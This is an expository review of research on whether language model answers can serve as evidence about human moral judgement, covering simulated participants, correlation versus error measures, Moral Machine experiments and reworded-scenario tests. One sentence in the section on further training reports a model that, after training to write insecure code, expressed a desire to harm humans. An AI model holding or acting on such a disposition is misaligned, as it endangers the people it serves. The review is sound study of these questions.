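# Whether language model responses can serve as evidence about human judgement and ethical reasoning

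## What is a model's answer supposed to be evidence of?

Developers train a language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further to act as an assistant. Since 2022, psychologists, economists and political scientists have given these models the dilemmas, surveys and games that they once gave only to people, and some have treated the answers as evidence about people. Other researchers ask a model moral questions to find out how well it reasons about ethics, or how it is likely to behave. An answer that helps with one of these purposes may be useless for another.

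In a 1986 study of fairness, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler described a hardware store that had been selling snow shovels for 15 dollars and raised the price to 20 the morning after a large snowstorm. They asked survey respondents whether this was completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair, and 82% chose "unfair" or "very unfair". Horton (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, gave the same question to GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, and told it which political outlook to answer from. GPT-3 answered "acceptable" with a moderate or libertarian outlook and "unfair" with a liberal or conservative one. With a socialist outlook, it answered "unfair" when the wording was that the store "changes" the price and "very unfair" when the wording was "raises".

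A respondent who calls the price unfair is normally reporting an opinion, even if she formed it on the spot. GPT-3 produced the answer "unfair" by a different process.

### How a model produces an answer

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word of a text by adjusting its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the word that actually follows becomes more probable. The text includes books, news articles and forum discussions, and much of it consists of people judging one another and explaining themselves. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that predicting such text well requires some representation of the people in it. In one of their examples, a woman asks a former colleague to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of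 them knows and wants.

Post-training adjusts the same parameters on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant". The developer reinforces helpful, accurate and thoughtful responses and discourages harmful or inaccurate ones. Marks and colleagues describe pretraining as teaching the model to simulate many characters, and post-training as selecting and refining one of them, the Assistant. They are unsure how complete this account is, but either way, the developer's preferences influence the answer through post-training. If a post-trained model calls the shovel price unfair, the answer may partly reflect what many people have written about prices and partly reflect a company's idea of how an assistant should respond.

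The prompt is all the text the model receives before it begins to answer. It includes the question, the answer options and sometimes a persona prompt, which asks the model to answer as a person with certain traits, such as the political outlooks Horton used. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the prompt's influence with two sentence openings. A model might give "home" a higher probability than "bananas" after "Can you come", but a lower one after "Can you eat".

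The model then computes a probability p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) for every word or piece of a word xₙ that could follow the text so far. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the less probable words are drawn. If a model gives "unfair" a probability of 0.7 and "acceptable" 0.3, it will answer "unfair" in about seven runs out of ten, even though the question and the model stay the same. Researchers can also skip the draw. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) compute the probability of each permitted answer and divide it by the total for all permitted answers, which gives the proportions that endless repetition would produce.

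That 0.7 may differ from what a poll would find, because training text does not record opinions in their true proportions. Only some people write in public, as Horton acknowledges, and they choose what to write about. Post-training then changes the probabilities again. Horton does give a reason why the figure might sometimes work like a poll result. A model trained on millions of reports of a random number between 0 and 1 would return any number in the range about equally often, rather than repeating the average, 0.5.

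### Five targets

Researchers have used model answers as evidence of at least five things: the average human verdict, the spread of human verdicts, the reasons people have, the quality of a piece of ethical reasoning, and the model's own dispositions. A verdict is the final moral answer, given as a choice or a rating, without the reasons for it. In the shovel example, a researcher might want to know whether most people object to the higher price, how many do not object and who they are, and whether the objectors think the store is exploiting a need or breaking with a customary price. She might also ask whether the model's argument is any good, or whether the model would raise the price if it ran the shop.

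A model can easily match the average of people's answers without matching their spread. Imagine that a hundred people rate an act from 1 (very wrong) to 5 (perfectly fine), and that half of them choose 1 and half choose 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average exactly, but gives an answer that nobody chose. Similar mismatches occur in practice, at least outside morality. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) reports results for 34 models on a word-fluency task, in which participants list words that begin with a given letter. Many of the models produced a plausible average number of words, but none reproduced the full variation among people, and pooling the models did not fix this. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, cite six further comparisons in which model answers varied less than human ones.

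Agreement on verdicts is also weak evidence of shared reasons. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" as a fallacy. Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, point out that moral judgements depend heavily on a few structural features of a scenario: an intentional act, damage caused by that act, and a vulnerable victim. A system that detected only those features would agree with people on many ordinary cases, however those people had reached their verdicts. Asking the model for its reasons does not settle whether they match people's. Hullman and colleagues review experiments in which models' explanations left out parts of the prompt that had systematically changed the answer. People misreport their reasons too, but psychologists have had many years to learn how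 and when this happens.

The reasons people have aren't necessarily good ones either. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), which used the now old model GPT-3.5, found that participants tended to agree more with human justifications on relatively trivial matters and more with the model's justifications in complex moral scenarios. The preference for the model's justifications shows that they persuaded readers, but not that people reason that way or that the arguments were sound.

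A match with majority opinion is no better as a measure of quality. Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023) note in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* that American attitudes on LGBT issues shifted quickly in the 2000s. A model that reproduced the average view from before the shift would have matched new surveys less and less well, even though the merits of the arguments on each side had not changed. Yet Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar find in *Beyond Verdicts* that existing evaluations of moral competence focus mainly on whether models match human judgements. Even a good argument leaves room for doubt about the system that produced it, because a model may imitate reasoning without understanding. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* calls this the facsimile problem.

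A model's answer may also be evidence of the model's own dispositions, meaning how it tends to answer and act across situations. Horton gave GPT-3 a set of simple allocation games. In one, the player receives 400 dollars either way and decides whether another person receives 400 or 750. Among human players, 68% chose 750. GPT-3 chose equal shares when prompted to care only about fairness, and the larger total when prompted to care only about the total. Those choices mostly show that the model follows instructions. Without such instructions, it chose the larger total in every game, whereas people were divided in nearly all of them. The uninstructed choices are therefore a fair clue to GPT-3's dispositions but a poor guide to the range of human preferences.

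Further training can drastically change a model's moral answers while human opinion stays the same. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code and found that it then expressed a desire to harm humans.

### How strong the evidence is

An answer is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

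likelihood ratio = P(answer, if the hypothesis is true) / P(answer, if the hypothesis is false)

Multiplying the odds that a researcher gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio yields the odds she should give it afterwards.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher has tested a model on many acts that she already knows most people's views on. The model answers "wrong" for 95% of the acts that most people consider wrong and for 10% of the others. She then asks about a new act, and the model answers "wrong". That answer is 9.5 times as likely if most people consider the act wrong as it is if they do not. If she began with even odds, she should now be about 90% confident that most people consider the act wrong.

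Suppose instead that the two rates are 90% and 80%. This model agrees with people about nine in ten of the acts they condemn, but it also condemns most other acts. The ratio of the rates is about 1.1, so a researcher who was 50% confident that most people condemn an act would be only 53% confident after the model called it wrong. The model's rarer answer, "not wrong", would have been stronger evidence, since it is twice as probable when most people do not condemn the act as when they do (20% against 10%).

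Asking the same model again adds little evidence about human opinion. Twenty answers of "wrong" all come from the same parameters and prompt, so a model that is mistaken about opinion on this act will tend to be mistaken in every run. If the answers were independent, their ratios would multiply to more than 10 to 1 even for the weak model. Because they are not, repetition mainly measures the model's own probabilities more precisely. Horton considers the objection that a single model is a sample of one however often it answers, and replies that persona prompts can make it play different agents. Dillion and colleagues are less hopeful, holding that any given model can act as only a single participant.

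The ratio also depends on which hypotheses are being compared. The model with the rates of 95% and 10% might answer "wrong" about the shovels just as often whether people object because the store exploits a need or because they are attached to the old price. The ratio between those two explanations would then be 1, and the answer would be no evidence about people's reasons.

In real research the two rates are unknown, so a researcher has to estimate them from cases where she has both human and model answers, and assume that the new case resembles those. Harding and colleagues imagine a model that gives a surprising verdict on a short moral scenario for which no human data exist. People might give the same verdict, or the model might be responding to an odd feature of the wording, and the researcher can find out which only by doing further work with people. Harding and colleagues accept that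 if GPT-4 classifies controlled forest burns as morally good, this gives a little reassurance that some humans would judge similarly, but they object to counting every source of such small updates as experimental data. Memorisation makes the rates even harder to estimate. Hullman and colleagues explain that if the old cases appeared in the training text, success on them overstates how well the model will do on new ones. A likelihood ratio calculated from those cases will then be too high.

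### The origin of simulated participants

A simulated participant is a model that a researcher prompts to answer a study's questions as if it were a person. Three papers presented versions of this idea between August 2022 and January 2023, all based on GPT-3 or closely related models.

Aher and colleagues proposed the Turing Experiment, in which a model simulates a whole sample of participants in a known study, rather than passing for one person as in Alan Turing's imitation game. Researchers can then see which human behaviour the model reproduces and which it distorts. The prompts varied the participant's surname and title. In one, a "Ms. Olson" has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the model fills in her judgement. The larger models reproduced the established findings on bargaining over a sum of money, on misleading sentences and on obedience to authority. They failed on a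 wisdom-of-crowds task, where human guesses scatter around the truth. Most of the simulated participants gave the exact figure for obscure quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. Aher and colleagues suspected that training for truthfulness was responsible, in which case post-training had made the model a better assistant but a less accurate simulation of human participants.

Argyle and colleagues proposed "silicon sampling". They turned the background of each real respondent in a large American election survey into a first-person description and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person voted. People whose writing ends up in training text are not a representative population, so the method takes the mix of backgrounds from the survey and uses the model only to predict answers from those backgrounds. This works only if the model links backgrounds to answers correctly for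 each group, a property they called algorithmic fidelity. For 2016, GPT-3's average probability of a vote for Donald Trump was 0.432, compared with 0.477 in the survey. Argyle and colleagues claimed a match for groups, not individuals, and only within American politics. They thought a researcher who had established fidelity in a domain could use a model there before collecting human data, or without collecting any.

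Horton made a weaker claim for models' answers. He called the model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Economists know that *Homo economicus* is unrealistic but use it to work out what a theory implies. Horton wanted to use model experiments in a similar way. His experiments cost about 50 dollars in total, and a researcher could try dozens of variations in an afternoon, but the interesting results would still need to be confirmed in people.

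Moral psychology became the test case in 2023, when Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral ratings with human ones and reported a very close match. They had doubted beforehand that a model could do this, and others had argued that human morality was especially hard for language models to capture, so success there seemed to promise success elsewhere. The field was also convenient because much of it already relied on short written scenarios and rating scales, which researchers can paste into a prompt without redesigning the study. Dillion and colleagues themselves cautioned that the explicit features that drive moral judgements may make them unusually easy to predict from text, and they called the finding "just one anecdote". Nevertheless, according to *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), the finding was soon taken to suggest that models had strong potential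 to replace human participants, at least in structured, scenario-based tasks.

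## Do models give the same moral verdicts as people?

Models and people usually rank everyday acts in nearly the same order, from very immoral to very moral. Their exact ratings match less closely, often because the models' ratings are more extreme. When a dilemma forces a choice between lives, most models share the broadest human preferences, such as saving more people rather than fewer, but they differ from people on several others.

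In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a very close match between GPT-3.5's moral ratings and people's on short scenarios from five published papers. They first gave the model sixteen of these scenarios, then had it rate another 464 on a scale from -4 (very immoral) to 4 (very moral). The acts included yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings had a correlation of .95 with the average human ratings. A correlation, written r, ranges from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of ratings rise and fall together. Earlier language models had reached .79 on a cruder version of the task, which asked only whether an act was immoral.

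The correlation of .95 is good evidence that GPT-3.5 could distinguish the acts people condemn from those they praise. Dillion and colleagues checked whether the model had memorised the scenarios, which came from published papers, and ruled this out. The correlation also stayed above .93 across the genders and age groups they examined. This does not show that GPT-3.5 could distinguish between the groups, because if men and women rate most acts alike, a single set of ratings will correlate highly with both.

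The result is much weaker evidence about finer distinctions. Suppose people rate eight acts at -4, -3, -2, -1, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model gives every bad act -2 and every good act 2. The model rates a murder the same as a petty lie, yet its ratings correlate with the human ones at .91. A high correlation is fairly easy to reach when a set of scenarios mixes plainly good acts with plainly bad ones, as the 464 scenarios did.

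A high correlation can also hide individual mistakes, because a few mistakes hardly lower a correlation calculated over hundreds of scenarios. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It was also harsher than people about killing enemies in war. Dillion and colleagues suspected that the model had trouble where intuitions compete, such as team loyalty and good sportsmanship. Models may make more of these mistakes outside the laboratory. Snoswell and colleagues, who surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of models, object that most tests use carefully curated scenarios. A one-sentence scenario doesn't test whether a model can pick out the facts that matter, because its writer has already done so.

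### Why a high correlation is not agreement

If people rate five acts at -2, -1, 0, 1 and 2, and a model rates them at -4, -2, 0, 2 and 4, the correlation is 1, but the model is wrong about four of the five acts. Its absolute errors, the distances between its ratings and the human ones, are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, or 1.2 on average. A model that rated every act two points too high would also have a correlation of 1.

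The reason is in the formula. If hᵢ is the average human rating of act i, mᵢ is the model's rating, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages over all the acts, then

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

Subtracting the averages removes any constant difference between the model's ratings and people's, and the division removes any difference in how widely the ratings are spread, so the result reflects only how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together.

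Researchers who care about the ratings themselves often report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of (mᵢ − hᵢ)². It splits into three parts:

MSE = (m̄ − h̄)² + (sₘ − sₕ)² + 2sₘsₕ(1 − r)

Here sₘ and sₕ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, which measure how far each set spreads around its average. The first part is large if the model's ratings are too lenient or too harsh overall, and the second is large if they are too spread out or too close together. The correlation appears only in the third part. In the example with the doubled ratings, the MSE is 2, and all of it comes from the second part.

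Stretched ratings will do no harm if a researcher only needs to pick the twenty worst acts from a list of two hundred. But if she wants to know whether people consider an act slightly wrong or very wrong, she can't tell from a correlation of .95 whether to trust the model's rating.

### How far apart the ratings are

Matthew Grizzard, a communication researcher, and his colleagues tested the ratings themselves in a study in *Scientific Reports*. They used GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 behind the .95 result. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared the models' ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with average ratings from 940 people. The correlations were again high, but the researchers found clear gaps between the models and people in 52 of the 60 situations. The models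 tended to rate good and neutral actions more favourably than people did, and bad actions more harshly, which is roughly the pattern of the doubled ratings.

The models also gave few distinct scores. Across the 60 situations, one used only nine and the other 16, whereas the human ratings had 57 distinct values. The comparison is a little unfair, because each human rating is an average over many people, which can fall almost anywhere on the scale even if each person uses only a few round numbers. A single rating tends to be a round number. The clumping is still a problem for anyone using the ratings, because the models gave identical scores to situations that people judged very differently.

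Exaggeration also occurs outside rating scales of this kind. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight published experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One concerned people's known tendency to see an act as more of a cause of what follows if the act is morally abnormal. The models matched people better in some experiments than in others, and GPT-4 was clearly the closest overall. Even where the correlation was high, the models tended to exaggerate the effects found in people, partly because their answers varied less.

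Low variation can have this result because psychologists often express an effect as the difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A difference of half a point is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 1, but an effect of 2 if it is 0.25. A researcher who planned a study using the larger figure from a model would recruit about a sixteenth of the participants she needed.

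Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, replied to several criticisms of this kind with a new comparison. They used 72 scenarios from the 2023 study and 72 rewritten versions that changed the help or harm done, the victim's vulnerability or the agent's intention, so the rewritten versions were unlikely to be in the models' training data. A sample of 727 Americans, representative in age, gender and ethnicity, and four models rated the scenarios from -4 to 4. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

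Overall correlations ranged from .93 for GPT-3.5 to .97 for GPT-5. They were somewhat lower on the rewritten scenarios (.89 to .95) than on the originals (.97 to .98), although the absolute error was not significantly larger. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* had reported much worse agreement on its own reworded scenarios, and the two teams disagree about why. The table below shows the errors over all 144 scenarios. The right-hand column is the square root of the MSE, which expresses the error in points on the scale.

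| Model | MSE | Square root, in scale points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-32B | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.92 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 had the highest correlation of the four, but its squared error was nearly twice Qwen's. Its ratings were neither too high nor too low on average, so by the three-part formula the extra error must come from how widely it spread them. Given what Grizzard and colleagues found with earlier OpenAI models, the most likely explanation is that GPT-5's ratings were too extreme.

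GPT-3.5 rated the original scenarios more negatively than people did, while the other three models showed no significant bias in either direction. Dillion and colleagues suggest that newer models may therefore over- or underestimate human ratings less systematically than older ones. But a test of average bias cannot detect stretching. A model that rates good acts too positively and bad acts too negatively can show no significant average bias if the scenarios include enough of each, because the overestimates and underestimates offset each other. In the example with the doubled ratings, they cancel exactly.

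### A human yardstick

Human averages are not exact either, since a different sample of people would give slightly different ones. To measure this variation, Dillion and colleagues randomly split their participants in half 1,000 times and compared the two halves' average ratings. The halves differed by 0.23 points on average, and the difference was statistically significant every time. Since two random halves of one sample are about as similar as two groups can be, the researchers concluded that a significant gap between a model and people is not enough to show that the gap matters in practice.

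They are right about significance tests, and the same caution applies to any count of situations with gaps, including 52 out of 60, because a count doesn't measure how large the gaps are. But the models' ratings were much further from people's than the two halves of the human sample were from each other. If the models' errors roughly follow a bell curve, Qwen's ratings were off by about 0.6 points on average and GPT-5's by about 0.8, compared with 0.23 between the halves. Even 0.23 is a lenient standard for the models, because averages from half the raters are noisier than averages from the full sample. A model that gave the exact population averages would miss the full sample's averages by only about 0.12 points.

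An error of this size matters most when people rate two acts similarly. Suppose a researcher asks Qwen which of two acts people consider worse, and its errors on the two acts are unrelated. Qwen will get the order right about 97% of the time if people rate the acts two points apart, but only about two-thirds of the time if they rate them half a point apart. Many experiments in moral psychology test for differences as small as the latter, such as whether an act seems slightly worse when the agent foresaw the harm.

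The second dataset in the 2026 paper shows how much a correlation depends on the questions. It consisted mainly of 36 questions about family and gender roles from a survey in 32 countries. The survey appeared in August 2025, after the training cutoffs of the two models that Dillion and colleagues tested on it. Across the pooled countries, GPT-4.1's estimates of the average answers correlated with the real averages at .68, and those of Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, at .52. Yet their squared errors were 0.25 and 0.23, smaller than for any model on the moral scenarios.

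Average answers to survey questions of this sort lie close together, so a model can come close to every average and still rank them in the wrong order. The moral scenarios range from cruelty to rescue, so a model can rank them largely correctly even if many of its ratings are off by a point. The two datasets also use different response scales, so the errors on them are not directly comparable. Neither the .97 nor the .52 is a general measure of how well models match human moral judgements.

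### Choices between lives

Unlike a rating, a dilemma doesn't let a model hedge, but a single dilemma is a poor basis for comparing models with people if people disagree about it. In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, a 2026 paper, ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet faced a version of the trolley problem with three options. Both chose to flip a switch, sacrificing one person to save several. Among the bilingual students who had answered it in an earlier study, 34% chose the switch, 26.9% chose to push a man in front of the trolley, and 39.2% chose to do nothing. No option had a majority, and the models didn't pick the most common one, so there is no clear answer to whether they agree with people.

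The Moral Machine, an online experiment by Awad and colleagues, avoids this problem by using a very large number of dilemmas and measuring preferences instead of single verdicts. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and somebody will die. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, turned the scenarios into text and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM 2 and Llama 2. In one scenario, the car can continue and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the man, woman and boy inside. The model had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2".

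The software generates the scenarios at random, varying nine things, among them the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status, whether they are obeying the law, and whether they are in the car. This is a conjoint design, meaning that many features vary at once and the researcher recovers the influence of each from the overall pattern of choices. Because the features vary independently, the others balance out over thousands of scenarios. The influence of a feature is then a simple difference, known as the average marginal component effect:

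AMCE = P(spared, with the feature) − P(spared, with the alternative)

If a model chooses between humans and pets 1,000 times and spares the humans in 800, the AMCE for humans is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which is about the same as the value for people. A value of 0 means the feature makes no difference, and a negative value means the model favours the alternative.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) extended the test to 52 models, with 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. Most models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, as people do, but many had much stronger preferences than people. GPT-4 scored above 0.9 on both preferences, where 0 means no preference and 1 means always sparing the favoured group. It therefore spared humans over pets in more than 95% of cases, compared with about 80% for people. It also favoured pedestrians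 over passengers at 0.5 and women over men at 0.4, compared with about 0.1 for each among people.

Some models' preferences were the opposite of people's. People slightly favour athletes over obese characters (0.2), but GPT-4, GPT-4o, the Gemini models and several Claude models favoured the less fit. Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku also favoured characters of low social status and, unlike people, passengers over pedestrians. GPT-4o only weakly favoured the young (0.2, against 0.5 for people), and later versions of GPT-3.5 had almost no preference for them. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto suggest that models may have learned from their training text principles about protecting the vulnerable, and applied them too rigidly. Post-training against discriminatory answers could have a similar effect.

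These departures may not all be faults. The German ethics code for automated driving, which bin Ahmad and Takemoto cite, calls for equal treatment regardless of demographic characteristics, so a model that ignored fitness and status would follow the code more closely even though it agreed less with people. The human benchmark also has a weakness, because visitors to the Moral Machine website were not a representative sample of any population.

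Bin Ahmad and Takemoto calculated each model's overall distance from people by squaring the gap on each of the nine preferences, adding the squares and taking the square root. The January 2024 version of GPT-4 was closest to people, with a distance of 0.6, equivalent to a gap of 0.2 on every preference. The median distance was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open ones.

A model that chose at random would have an AMCE of 0 on every preference, and its distance from the rounded human values in the study would be about 1.1 or 1.2. The median open model was therefore no closer to people than random choice would be, and neither was Claude 3 Opus, at 1.2. But Claude 3 Opus was not choosing at random, since it strongly favoured humans over pets. The distance counts an exaggerated preference in the same way as a missing or reversed one. A correlation has the opposite defect of ignoring exaggeration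 altogether. Reading the nine preferences separately is more informative than either summary.

Larger open models tended to be closer to people. Across the open models, the rank correlation between size and distance was -.54, and those with more than 10 billion parameters had a median distance of 0.9, the same as proprietary models. But size doesn't explain all of the variation. In Llama 3.1, the 70-billion-parameter model had a distance of 0.7 and the 8-billion-parameter model had 1.6, while in the previous release, Llama 3, the same two sizes had distances of 0.7 and 0.8.

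These figures also leave out every scenario in which a model declined to choose. In Takemoto's study, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave a usable answer about 95% of the time and the smaller Llama 2 model about 80%. The larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model almost never gave one, and Takemoto dropped it from the analysis. If a model declines the most troubling dilemmas more often than the rest, its measured preferences give too much weight to the easier ones.

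### Which generations of models the evidence covers

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest model in any of these comparisons, and it appears in only one of them. The newest models in the Moral Machine results are from 2024, and include o1, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.3. Grizzard and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and Almeida and colleagues tested models from 2023. The trolley comparison was published recently but tested an older model, ChatGPT-4.

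Newer models don't consistently agree more with people. On the moral scenarios, the squared error of OpenAI's models fell from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5. On the Moral Machine, however, their distance from people's judgements rose from 0.6 to 0.8 for GPT-4 to 0.9 to 1.0 for GPT-4o. Even a minor update can reverse a preference. Version 001 of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an AMCE of -0.7, while version 002 favoured pedestrians, with an AMCE of 0.7.

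## Does the agreement survive a change of wording?

Researchers can also test a model's agreement with people by asking the same model a changed version of the question. Some changes alter what happens in the scenario, such as turning an accident into a deliberate act. People will then change their verdict, and a humanlike judge should do the same. Other changes affect only how the question looks, such as labelling the options "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and should not affect the verdict.

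A model has to pass both tests, because one that rated every act as wrong would give the same answers after relabelling but would also rate a rescue as wrong.

### Memory and judgement

A model may agree with people on published scenarios because it saw those scenarios in training. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, and a model can predict a frequently repeated passage by memorizing it. If the training text includes a list of scenarios with their average ratings, the model can produce the right rating without weighing anything the scenario describes. Its answers would look like good judgement as long as researchers used the same list. Sarah Schröder and her colleagues argue in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that the scenarios behind the .95 correlation used wording that was frequent in the training text, and that the scenarios themselves may have been in it.

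A model may agree with people because it has learned which phrases usually go with approval, even if the test item was not in its training data. This is harder to rule out than memorization of the item. People who write about wrongfully convicted prisoners usually want them released, so a model could learn to rate almost any sentence containing those words as acceptable. It would then also do well on many new scenarios, as long as they described familiar acts in familiar phrases. To detect this, a researcher has to keep the phrases and change the act.

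### Nearly the same words, a different act

Schröder and colleagues tested this with 30 of the 2023 scenarios. They changed a few words in each, or in one case a single letter, so that a person who had cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" now did it "to shave him". They randomly assigned 374 people in the United States to rate either the original or the altered versions, again from -4 to 4. Four models rated both versions ten times each: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on answers from psychology experiments.

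The table shows the average ratings for six of the pairs, before and after the change.

| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Taking a shortcut on → running on a marathon course in order to win | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
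| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → food for one's children | 2.56 → -0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame → shave him | -2.94 → 0.48 | -3.90 → -3.82 |
| Closing the lift before an elderly neighbour → mosquito gets in | -2.36 → 1.22 | -3.47 → -3.28 |

Across all 30 pairs, people's ratings shifted by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The other models fell in between, at 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur. The human average crossed zero in eight pairs, from ethical to unethical or the other way, while GPT-4o-mini's rating did not cross zero in any pair.

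The correlation between ratings of the original and altered scenarios was .54 for people and .99 for GPT-4o-mini, so the model put the altered acts in almost exactly the same order as the originals. In effect, it rated the altered scenarios as if they were the originals, since those ratings correlated at .98 with people's ratings of the originals but at only .53 with people's ratings of the altered versions.

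Schröder and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that a trained system can be expected to do well on new cases if they resemble the cases it learned from. For a language model, they argue, the resemblance that counts is between sequences of words, because it receives only text in training. Two sentences that differ by one word are similar in this sense even if they describe opposite acts. Earlier language models treated "good" and "bad" as very similar for this reason. Larger models make that mistake less often, but Schröder and colleagues cite a more recent example from tests of whether a model can work out what a character believes. Models failed to account for small changes to the story, such as making a container transparent, and gave absurd answers.

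Their own data only partly fit this account. Four of the 30 pairs make up more than half of GPT-4o-mini's total shift, and in two of those it shifted more than people did. For example, it became much more lenient when a student copied a classmate's notes instead of an answer sheet. If only closeness of wording mattered, there would be no obvious reason for it to respond to that change and not to the one about the prisoners.

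The Llama models fit the account even less well. Their correlations between original and altered ratings were .80 and .83. Neither differed significantly from people's .54 after correction for multiple tests, but with only 30 scenarios, a fairly large difference can go undetected. In a second analysis, separate regression lines for people's changes and the model's changes fitted significantly better than a single line, for both Llama and Centaur. Both models' ratings also matched people's less closely on the altered scenarios (.64 and .61) than on the originals (.99).

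### Were the altered scenarios too strange?

Some of the altered scenarios are confusing. In one, a person "rescued a tree from an injured kitten". People gave this an average rating of 0.80, but it is unclear what act they were rating, so a model that gives a different rating has not obviously misjudged anything.

Dillion and colleagues made this objection in 2026 and collected evidence for it. Their participants rated the scenarios for clarity as well as morality, and found the altered Schröder items the most confusing, with an average confusion rating of 2.70, against 1.45 for the originals. They also disagreed more about how moral the altered acts were (standard deviation 1.66, against 1.30). On the 72 scenarios that Dillion and colleagues rewrote themselves, confusion averaged only 1.58, and the models' errors were just 0.08 points larger than on the originals.

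On the Schröder items the models' errors grew by 1.08 points. Dillion and colleagues then estimated how much of this extra error came from the items being confusing. For each pair, they compared the extra error on the altered version with the extra confusion and, in a further step, the extra disagreement among people:

extra error = a + b × (extra confusion) + c × (extra disagreement)

The constant a is the extra error expected in a pair whose two versions are equally clear and equally divisive. With neither control, a is the full extra error of 1.08. Controlling for confusion reduced it to 0.63, which was still statistically significant. Controlling for divisiveness as well reduced it to 0.44, which was not significant. They concluded that unstable human ratings of confusing items probably caused much of the poor performance.

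The first step of this argument is fairly convincing. Confusion accounts for a good part of the gap, and the models' errors tended to be larger on more confusing scenarios. The second step is weaker because the 95% confidence interval around 0.44 runs from -0.21 to 1.08, so the data are compatible with no remaining gap or with the whole original gap.

It is also unclear what the control for disagreement removes. When people disagree, the average of a limited sample is less exact, so a model will appear to miss it by more even if its judgement is no worse. The split-half comparison in the same paper implies roughly 90 raters per scenario. If about as many people rated the Schröder items, the extra noise from their disagreement would add at most about 0.03 points to a model's error. The control removed 0.19, so most of that must have another source. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement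 also reflects how contested a scenario is, and that their result does not rule out models getting worse as scenarios get harder.

People may disagree partly because some of them overlook the changed word, which is the kind of error Schröder and colleagues set out to study. In their data, people were most divided over the altered scenario about rightfully convicted prisoners, with a standard deviation of 2.93. The sentence is clear, but a hurried reader could take "rightfully" for "wrongfully" and approve. If some people make this mistake, as the model does, controlling for disagreement will remove part of the model's failure along with the confusion.

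The participants and the models also received the same instructions, which warned that some behaviours might seem strange and that the surprising words were not errors, and told them to assume the act had happened. A person who reads about the tree and the kitten might reasonably assume a slip and rate the ordinary rescue instead. GPT-4o-mini's rating of 3.61 looks like the result of such a correction, despite the instruction not to treat the words as errors. The warning cannot have removed all the confusion, but it makes the model's answers harder to excuse as a misunderstanding.

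Strangeness doesn't explain the clearest failures in the table. GPT-4o-mini rated running on a marathon course in order to win near the bottom of the scale, though there is nothing odd about doing that. It rated paying off debts before buying food for one's children near the top, though people who read that scenario had no trouble judging it.

The two sets of rewrites may test different abilities. Schröder and colleagues changed the act but kept the wording as close as they could, while Dillion and colleagues changed the wording as well as the meaning. Larger changes in wording give a model more clues to the new verdict. A comparison of errors also doesn't show how far each rewrite moved people's ratings. If many of the rewritten acts were about as good or bad as the originals, a model that relied on textual similarity would have done well on them too.

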